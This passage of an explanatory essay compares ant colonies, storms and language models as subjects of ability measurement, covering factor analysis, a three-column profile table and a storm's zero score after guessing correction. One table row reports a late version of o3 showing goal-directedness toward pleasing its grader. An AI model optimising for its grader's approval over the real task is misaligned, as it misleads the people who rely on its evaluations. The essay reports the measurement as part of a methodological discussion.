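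Among language models, computing power, data and training methods could play the role of age. Newer models generally have more computing power, more data and better training methods, which can improve many skills at once. Ant colonies don't improve in this way, so we have no reason to expect a colony that is good at choosing nests to be good at carrying loads. Biologists could find out by giving many colonies both tasks. If colonies that did better at one task also tended to do better at the other, colonies would have a common factor too, but it could still be a different one, because different causes can produce similar correlations.

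Factor analysis also can't detect what all language models share. They can all answer written questions in writing, so this ability never appears as a factor, even though it is one of the most obvious differences between a language model and an ant colony.

To put colonies and models on one scale, we would need several tests that both can take, with results that follow the same pattern in both groups. The puzzle with the T-shaped load comes closest, since ants and people have both tried it and a language model could try it in a simulation. But one shared test can't establish a common factor, which is a pattern across several tests.

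### One profile for three systems

We can try to fill in a profile for an ant colony, a storm and a language model, because a profile doesn't need a common scale. An entry is "measured" if researchers have a result, and "testable" if they could get one. It is zero if the system can take the test but shows none of the ability. It makes no sense if nothing the system does would count as taking the test.

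| Ability or property | Ant colony | Storm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a T-shaped load through two doorways | Measured: groups of about 80 always succeeded, given time | Makes no sense | Testable in a simulation |
| Keeping the same preference when a decoy appears | Measured: decoys made no difference | Makes no sense | Testable with written choices |
| Natural science, from 0 to "5 or more" | Makes no sense | Makes no sense | Measured: 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B |
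| Storing long-term memories, out of 10% | Makes no sense for a test about stories and films | Makes no sense | Measured: zero for GPT-5 |
| Goal-directedness (MEG), out of 0.69 for two options | Testable, from its choices between two paths | Zero, because it has no alternative actions | Measured: about 0.35 for a late version of o3, for the goal of pleasing its grader |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Makes no sense | Makes no sense | Measured: 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 |
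| Danger to others | Testable, once we say to whom | Measurable in deaths and damage | Testable, once we say to whom and with which tools |

The last column combines four models of different ages, so it shows which entries are possible, not the profile of any one system. The storm's only entry above zero is for danger, which isn't an ability. Oldenburg and colleagues wrote of danger to "other agents", which suggests that the dangerous thing must be an agent too. Without that condition, their list would again cover the weather.

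Someone could turn the storm's "makes no sense" into a number by inventing a code. Suppose that wind from the north means answer A, from the east B, from the south C and from the west D. If all four directions are equally likely and have nothing to do with the questions, the storm will get about 25% on a multiple-choice science test. After the standard correction for guessing, its score is

(0.25 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0

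We can't learn anything about storms from this zero, because it only describes our code. GPT-5's zero for storing memories is informative because GPT-5 can understand the request to recall yesterday's conversation and still fail to do it.

To rank the three systems by their totals, we would have to count every "makes no sense" as zero. The colony would then tie with GPT-5 on memory, even though a pheromone trail records where ants have walked. We would also have to choose which abilities to include, and that choice could reverse the ranking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten-ability definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of human ones, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors.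 That division is hard to apply to ants, which choose their paths by smell. In a profile made up mainly of smell, touch and movement, the language model would have most of the "makes no sense" entries.
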